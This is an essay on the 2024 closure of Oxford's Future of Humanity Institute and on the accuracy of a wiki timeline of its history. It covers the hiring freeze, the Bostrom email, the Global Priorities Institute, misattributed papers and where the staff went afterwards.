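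In his blog post *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef, full of holes where odd fish can hide. In his comparison, FHI was a fish that outgrew its hole and had to either become vulnerable or enlarge the hole and annoy the neighbours. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion had heard that the trouble came largely from GovAI and the Research Scholars Programme hiring many junior people, which the university dislikes. Another commenter called this misleading, or at best a small part of the story.

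The rapid-growth explanation is only gossip, but it fits the dates better than bad manners alone. FHI had been difficult to deal with since at least 2011 and had survived. Its hiring boom began in 2017 and 2018, and the freeze followed within about three years. The two explanations are also compatible, because careless paperwork is a much bigger nuisance when it comes from forty people instead of ten.

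### The email and longtermism

Many outsiders connected the closure with Bostrom's email or with FHI's philosophy. Torres and other critics took the email and his apology as evidence that eugenics was the real motive behind longtermism. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* describes effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". The Guardian's headline called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", and according to Ough, the article revisited effective altruism's scandals.

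Other coverage repeats FHI's version. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes the closing statement on the freeze, and Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, reports that Bostrom also complained of a "pressure to conform".

The timeline has no row for the freeze and lists the email controversy as an event that "leads to" the closure. The controversy can't be the complete explanation, because the freeze began more than two years before the apology. By the time anyone outside the old mailing list was discussing the email, GovAI had left, Cotton-Barratt had resigned, and FHI had lost all the staff it had gained since 2017.

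Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had anything to do with its decision, and it said no. This denial is weaker evidence than the dates, because Oxford had just investigated Bostrom over the email and found in his favour. It would have been very awkward to then tell him that it was closing his institute over the same email.

The scandal could still have affected the final decision. The Faculty decided against renewing the contracts within about four months of the August finding. The affair may have convinced people at Oxford that FHI was no longer worth the trouble, or they may have already meant to close it and been waiting for the investigation to end. At FHI's "wake" in a pub, Toby Ord told friends and colleagues that its death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

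### Why nobody rescued it

FHI's senior staff discussed keeping Bostrom in charge of research while a chief executive took over management, which would have addressed much of Cotton-Barratt's criticism. They also discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university. FHI held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. FHI staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the transfer, but Asterisk reports no evidence of this.

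The scandal may have mattered most to FHI's chances of finding a new home. A college or another faculty would have had to volunteer to take FHI on, and after January 2023 that meant taking on a director whom the university had suspended. Bostrom also could not negotiate for FHI during the suspension. However, no dates have been published for the talks with Physics, so they may have failed before the apology.

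Leaving Oxford would not have required another part of the university to adopt FHI, and GovAI had shown in 2021 that a group could leave and do well. Staff were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020, before the worst of the restrictions and while FHI still had most of its people.

### The Global Priorities Institute

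The Faculty housed a second institute with similar interests, the Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to identify and address the world's most pressing problems. It employed Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism and a leading advocate of longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute outlived FHI, even though the FTX scandal had embarrassed the whole movement. This suggests that the Faculty did not close FHI simply to be rid of longtermists, or because it could not tolerate any big-picture institute.

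The Global Priorities Institute behaved more like a normal academic department than FHI did. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The Global Priorities Institute produced work that other academics could easily recognise, and its economics trainees went on to universities such as Stanford, MIT and Chicago. In 2024 this looked like good evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that an unusual institute could survive at Oxford if it was easier to work with.

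The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, about fifteen months after FHI, which weakens the comparison. It may have closed for quite different reasons, but people can no longer cite its survival as evidence that better manners would have saved FHI.

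## How accurate and complete is the timeline?

A row's reliability depends mostly on when an editor wrote it. In Timelines Wiki's version of 11 April 2026, the rows about events before 2018 are mostly sound. The 28 rows that editors added in late 2024 are much less reliable. One describes a paper that nobody at FHI wrote, and another gets the subject of an FHI report completely wrong.

### What holds up

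Seven rows record when somebody registered a domain name, and these are the easiest to check. Each footnote quotes the creation time from the public register, and all seven dates match. For example, the row for existential-risk.org is dated 19 July 2006, and the register lists the domain's creation at 23:23 that day. These rows are accurate but not very informative, and four of the seven sites are older than FHI.

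The rows about people and events also agree well with the Final Report. Sandberg gives the same dates for the start of Overcoming Bias (November 2006), the brain emulation workshop (2007), the hiring of Armstrong and Dewey (2011 and 2012) and the second Winter Intelligence conference (December 2012). The timeline records a $1,995,425 grant from Open Philanthropy in March 2017, and Sandberg reports £1.6 million, which is the same sum at about $1.25 to the pound.

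This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sandberg and the timeline's editors used some of the same documents. For Overcoming Bias, both cite a copy of FHI's updates page that the Internet Archive saved on 5 July 2007. Still, Sandberg worked at FHI throughout and would probably have noticed if the documents gave the wrong year for a workshop that led to his own report.

The timeline's dates differ slightly from Sandberg's in a few places. The timeline puts the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre in 2015, while Sandberg says it started in 2016. Both could be right, since the row cites a September 2015 announcement and the centre may have opened a few months later. The timeline also dates Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" to November 2018, while Sandberg's footnote cites the 2019 journal version.

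### Mistakes within the table

Some errors can be spotted from the timeline alone. The row for "The Unilateralist's Curse" first gives the paper's title as "How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?", and gives the correct title only at the end of the sentence. The incorrect title belongs to a 2005 paper by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, which has its own row.

The timeline lists GovAI's launch twice, in October–December 2017 and in February 2018. Sandberg dates the launch to 2017, so the earlier row is better. Anyone counting FHI's new projects from the table would count GovAI twice.

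The Final Report's date is more misleading. The timeline puts the report in January 2024, three months before the closure, but the report describes FHI closing on 16 April. The error probably comes from Oxford's online repository, which lists Sandberg's report under 1 January 2024 even though the same record gives a deposit date of 12 April. The repository also lists a 2021 FHI report under 1 January, so it may use that day when it has only the year.

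That can't explain why the timeline also puts Sandberg's blog post in January. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he writes that he handed in his laptop that day and that FHI ended "on a blustery spring day". The two misplaced rows make it look as though Sandberg published two pieces about FHI's end while it was still open. The mistake is easy to miss because the Faculty had already decided not to renew the staff's contracts.

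The timeline lists an expansion of FHI's Research Scholars Programme in September 2022, with new tracks in AI governance, biosecurity and macrostrategy. This is hard to believe, because the freeze was still in force, Cotton-Barratt no longer ran the programme, and GovAI, the obvious home for a governance track, had left Oxford.

The footnote for the expansion cites a copy of the programme's web page saved on 15 September 2022. A saved page can show how FHI described the programme, but not that the programme grew that month. FHI may have won an exception to the freeze, so the row could still be true, but it needs better evidence before it is repeated.

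### Five rows against the originals

Five of the late rows looked suspicious enough to compare with the publications they describe, and all five need correcting. These were the rows most likely to be wrong, so they are a poor guide to the error rate in the rest of the table.

The only row for 2020 is about an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* that ranks government measures against COVID-19. The row attributes it to Nancy Haug, Oliver Gatalo, Alisa J. Kozik and Courtney Kuhlman, none of whom wrote it. The actual authors are Nils Haug and eight colleagues (Haug, Geyrhofer, Londei et al., 2020). They worked at institutions in Vienna, Paris, Rome and Santa Fe, and none of them lists FHI as an affiliation.

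FHI researchers did contribute to a similar study that came out the same month, *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020). The paper lists FHI among its affiliations, and its last author is Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's forecasting project. The timeline has no row for it.

The row for 27 August 2021 wrongly expands "QNRs" as "Quantitative National Risk Reports", which it describes as assessments of how exposed a country is to pandemics, misaligned AI and other dangers. *QNRs* (2021) is about a language for machines, and the letters stand for "quasilinguistic neural representations".

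In the report, Eric Drexler starts from the idea that ordinary language is a poor medium for neural networks, because a network learns by making many small adjustments and nobody can adjust a word slightly. He would replace words with embeddings, lists of numbers that can change by small amounts, and grammar with a graph of how the parts of a statement are connected. Machines could then build a library in this medium and search it by meaning.

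In a companion paper, *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) argues that machines need to write things worth keeping as well as learn by reading. The hope is that people could inspect and correct a library of this writing more easily than today's large models, whose knowledge is buried in their internal numbers. *QNRs* says the approach could complement or replace those models.

A reader who trusted the row would think FHI spent 2021 developing risk assessments for governments. FHI did some work of that kind, and Sandberg says it co-wrote *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks. The timeline omits that report but includes a national risk report that never existed.

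The timeline dates *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) to 5 September 2023 and lists Sandberg as an author. The paper came out in October 2021. It has eight authors, six of them at FHI, and Sandberg isn't one of them.

The paper distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. An honest AI says only what it believes, and a truthful one says only what is true. Honesty is harder to check because the checker has to know what the system believes. A system can also pass an honesty test while saying something false, because training that rewards a falsehood may lead the system to believe it.

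No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. One set of institutions would certify systems before release, and another would judge disputed statements afterwards. Evans and colleagues take seriously the danger that a government or company could capture these institutions and use them for censorship.

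The wrong date matters because ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By September 2023 it was common knowledge that chatbots make things up, so the paper would have joined a debate that many others had already entered. In October 2021, Evans and colleagues could still write that AI-produced text was "relatively rare". The wrong date also makes FHI look more productive in 2023 than it was, since Cotton-Barratt had resigned two years earlier.

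The timeline credits *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) to "researchers from FHI, including Anders Sandberg". The paper has nineteen authors, and only Patrick Butlin gives FHI as his affiliation. Sandberg is again not an author. The timeline also dates the paper to 28 August, but Butlin and colleagues posted it on 17 August.

FHI still contributed more to the paper than one name suggests. Butlin was joint first author with Robert Long, who had led FHI's programme on digital minds. They thank Bostrom for proposing the project and helping in its early stages.

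Butlin and colleagues take several scientific theories of consciousness and derive 14 "indicator properties" from them, such as having a limited workspace whose contents are available to all of a system's specialised parts. The more of these properties a system has, the stronger the case that it is conscious. This assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers dispute. They found no strong candidates among the systems they examined, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these properties.

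An editor of the timeline adds that the paper by Butlin and colleagues addresses the moral status of AI systems and the risks from conscious ones. The researchers recommend urgent work on the moral and social risks of building conscious AI, but say they do not address that topic themselves.

The timeline's row for *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) is accurate but incomplete. It names Seth Baum and Stuart Armstrong, but the paper has fourteen authors, including Sandberg. The timeline also credits Sandberg with two papers he did not write.

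### What is missing

The number of rows per year says more about the editors than about FHI:

| Year | Rows in the timeline | Google Scholar mentions of FHI |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 | 113 |
| 2015 | 15 | 139 |
| 2016 | 14 | 177 |
| 2017 | 17 | 230 |
| 2018 | 10 | 315 |
| 2019 | 7 | 355 |
| 2020 | 1 | 496 |

The Vienna paper is the only row for 2020, followed by two rows each for 2021 and 2022, four for 2023 and three for 2024. FHI was at its most crowded in late 2019, but a reader going by the row counts would think it peaked in 2017 and had nearly stopped by 2020. The timeline has only 17 rows for 2018 and 2019 together, the same number as for 2017, and those 17 include an article criticising an FHI paper, two annual reviews of the whole AI safety field and a conference run by the Future of Life Institute.

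Entries for some kinds of event stop even earlier. The last hire in the table is Piers Millett in August 2016, and the last workshop is from February 2017. Under its own rules, the page should include every research fellow, but it has no staff rows for Drexler, Ord or Allan Dafoe, who set up GovAI. The table covers FHI's hiring fairly well for the first decade but doesn't show that the institute later grew to 40 people.

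Because the "Big picture" table skips the years between 2015 and 2021, it goes almost directly from FHI's greatest success, *Superintelligence*, to its decline.

Four missing events do the most damage:

- **The £13.3 million grant (2018).** The last donation in the table is £15,000 for Gregory Lewis's research on biological risks, in September 2017. Without the far larger award a year later, it is hard to see how FHI could afford to expand, or how much it had come to depend on one donor.
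- ***The Precipice* (2020).** *Superintelligence* is the only popular book by FHI's staff on the dangers ahead that the timeline covers, which makes FHI look more exclusively concerned with AI than it was. Ord's book also covers nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord at the United Nations in 2021.
- **The freeze (from 2020).** This is the most serious omission. GovAI's departure looks like an ordinary spin-off if nobody mentions the restrictions it was escaping, and the thin years that follow look like a loss of energy. The row for the closure mentions "administrative disagreements" but not what they were, so a reader is likely to put most of the blame on Bostrom's email, which has its own row.
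- **The decision not to renew contracts (late 2023).** The closure appears to come suddenly in April 2024, when the Faculty had settled the fate of the remaining staff months before.

The timeline is also one-sided about the email. It has a row for Bostrom's apology in January 2023, but none for his suspension or for the university's finding in August that he was not a racist. Someone who read only the timeline could reasonably assume that the university had found against him.

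### After April 2024

In the last row, which covers the closure, an editor writes that FHI's legacy "endures" but doesn't say where any of the people went.

GovAI had the easiest time because it had been independent since 2021 and did not need a new home. In November 2024, Asterisk listed it first among the organisations FHI had left behind. Drexler was still working on AI governance and strategy, and Armstrong had co-founded a start-up trying to build fundamentally safe AI. Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School.

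Sandberg stayed in Oxford but planned to work more at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he hopes its Mimir Centre for Long Term Futures can become something like FHI for northern Europe, but he would not want an exact copy. He thinks FHI's staff shared a picture of the future that needed more constant challenge, and that several separate organisations could criticise each other, with the others surviving if one failed. He was also finishing *Grand Futures*, a very long book about the physical limits on what civilisations can achieve.

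Bostrom was in the Alps working on a book when FHI closed, and told Asterisk that the end came as a relief. *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do with their lives if superintelligent AI arrived and went well. Some readers took it as a sign that he had become more optimistic, which he denied. He said that describing the dangers had seemed more urgent when he wrote *Superintelligence*. He also thought *Deep Utopia* might be his last book, because books take years and he did not expect to have that long before AI matched human abilities.

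By late 2026, Bostrom was at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, whose name uses FHI's term for the study of humanity's long-run prospects. He, Ord and Sandberg also had a new connection at Oxford through an AI programme directed by the physicist Shivaji Sondhi. The programme's website, the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*, lists Sandberg as senior researcher and research lead, and Bostrom and Ord as senior affiliates.

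The programme holds small discussions and offers briefings to decision makers. It listed 14 discussions between February and October 2026, on subjects that would have suited FHI's seminars, including biological design with AI, data centres in orbit and AI that improves itself. Bostrom led one in May on life and purpose after superintelligence. In July the physicist David Deutsch, who had debated the limits of technology with Bostrom and Drexler at FHI in 2012, spoke about the limits of large language models.

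The programme is much smaller than FHI was, so it does not amount to the move to the Faculty of Physics that FHI had once attempted. The University of Oxford lists a director, Sandberg, an advisory board and a group of affiliates, most of whom have their main jobs elsewhere. It lists no junior researchers, who had made up much of FHI at its peak.
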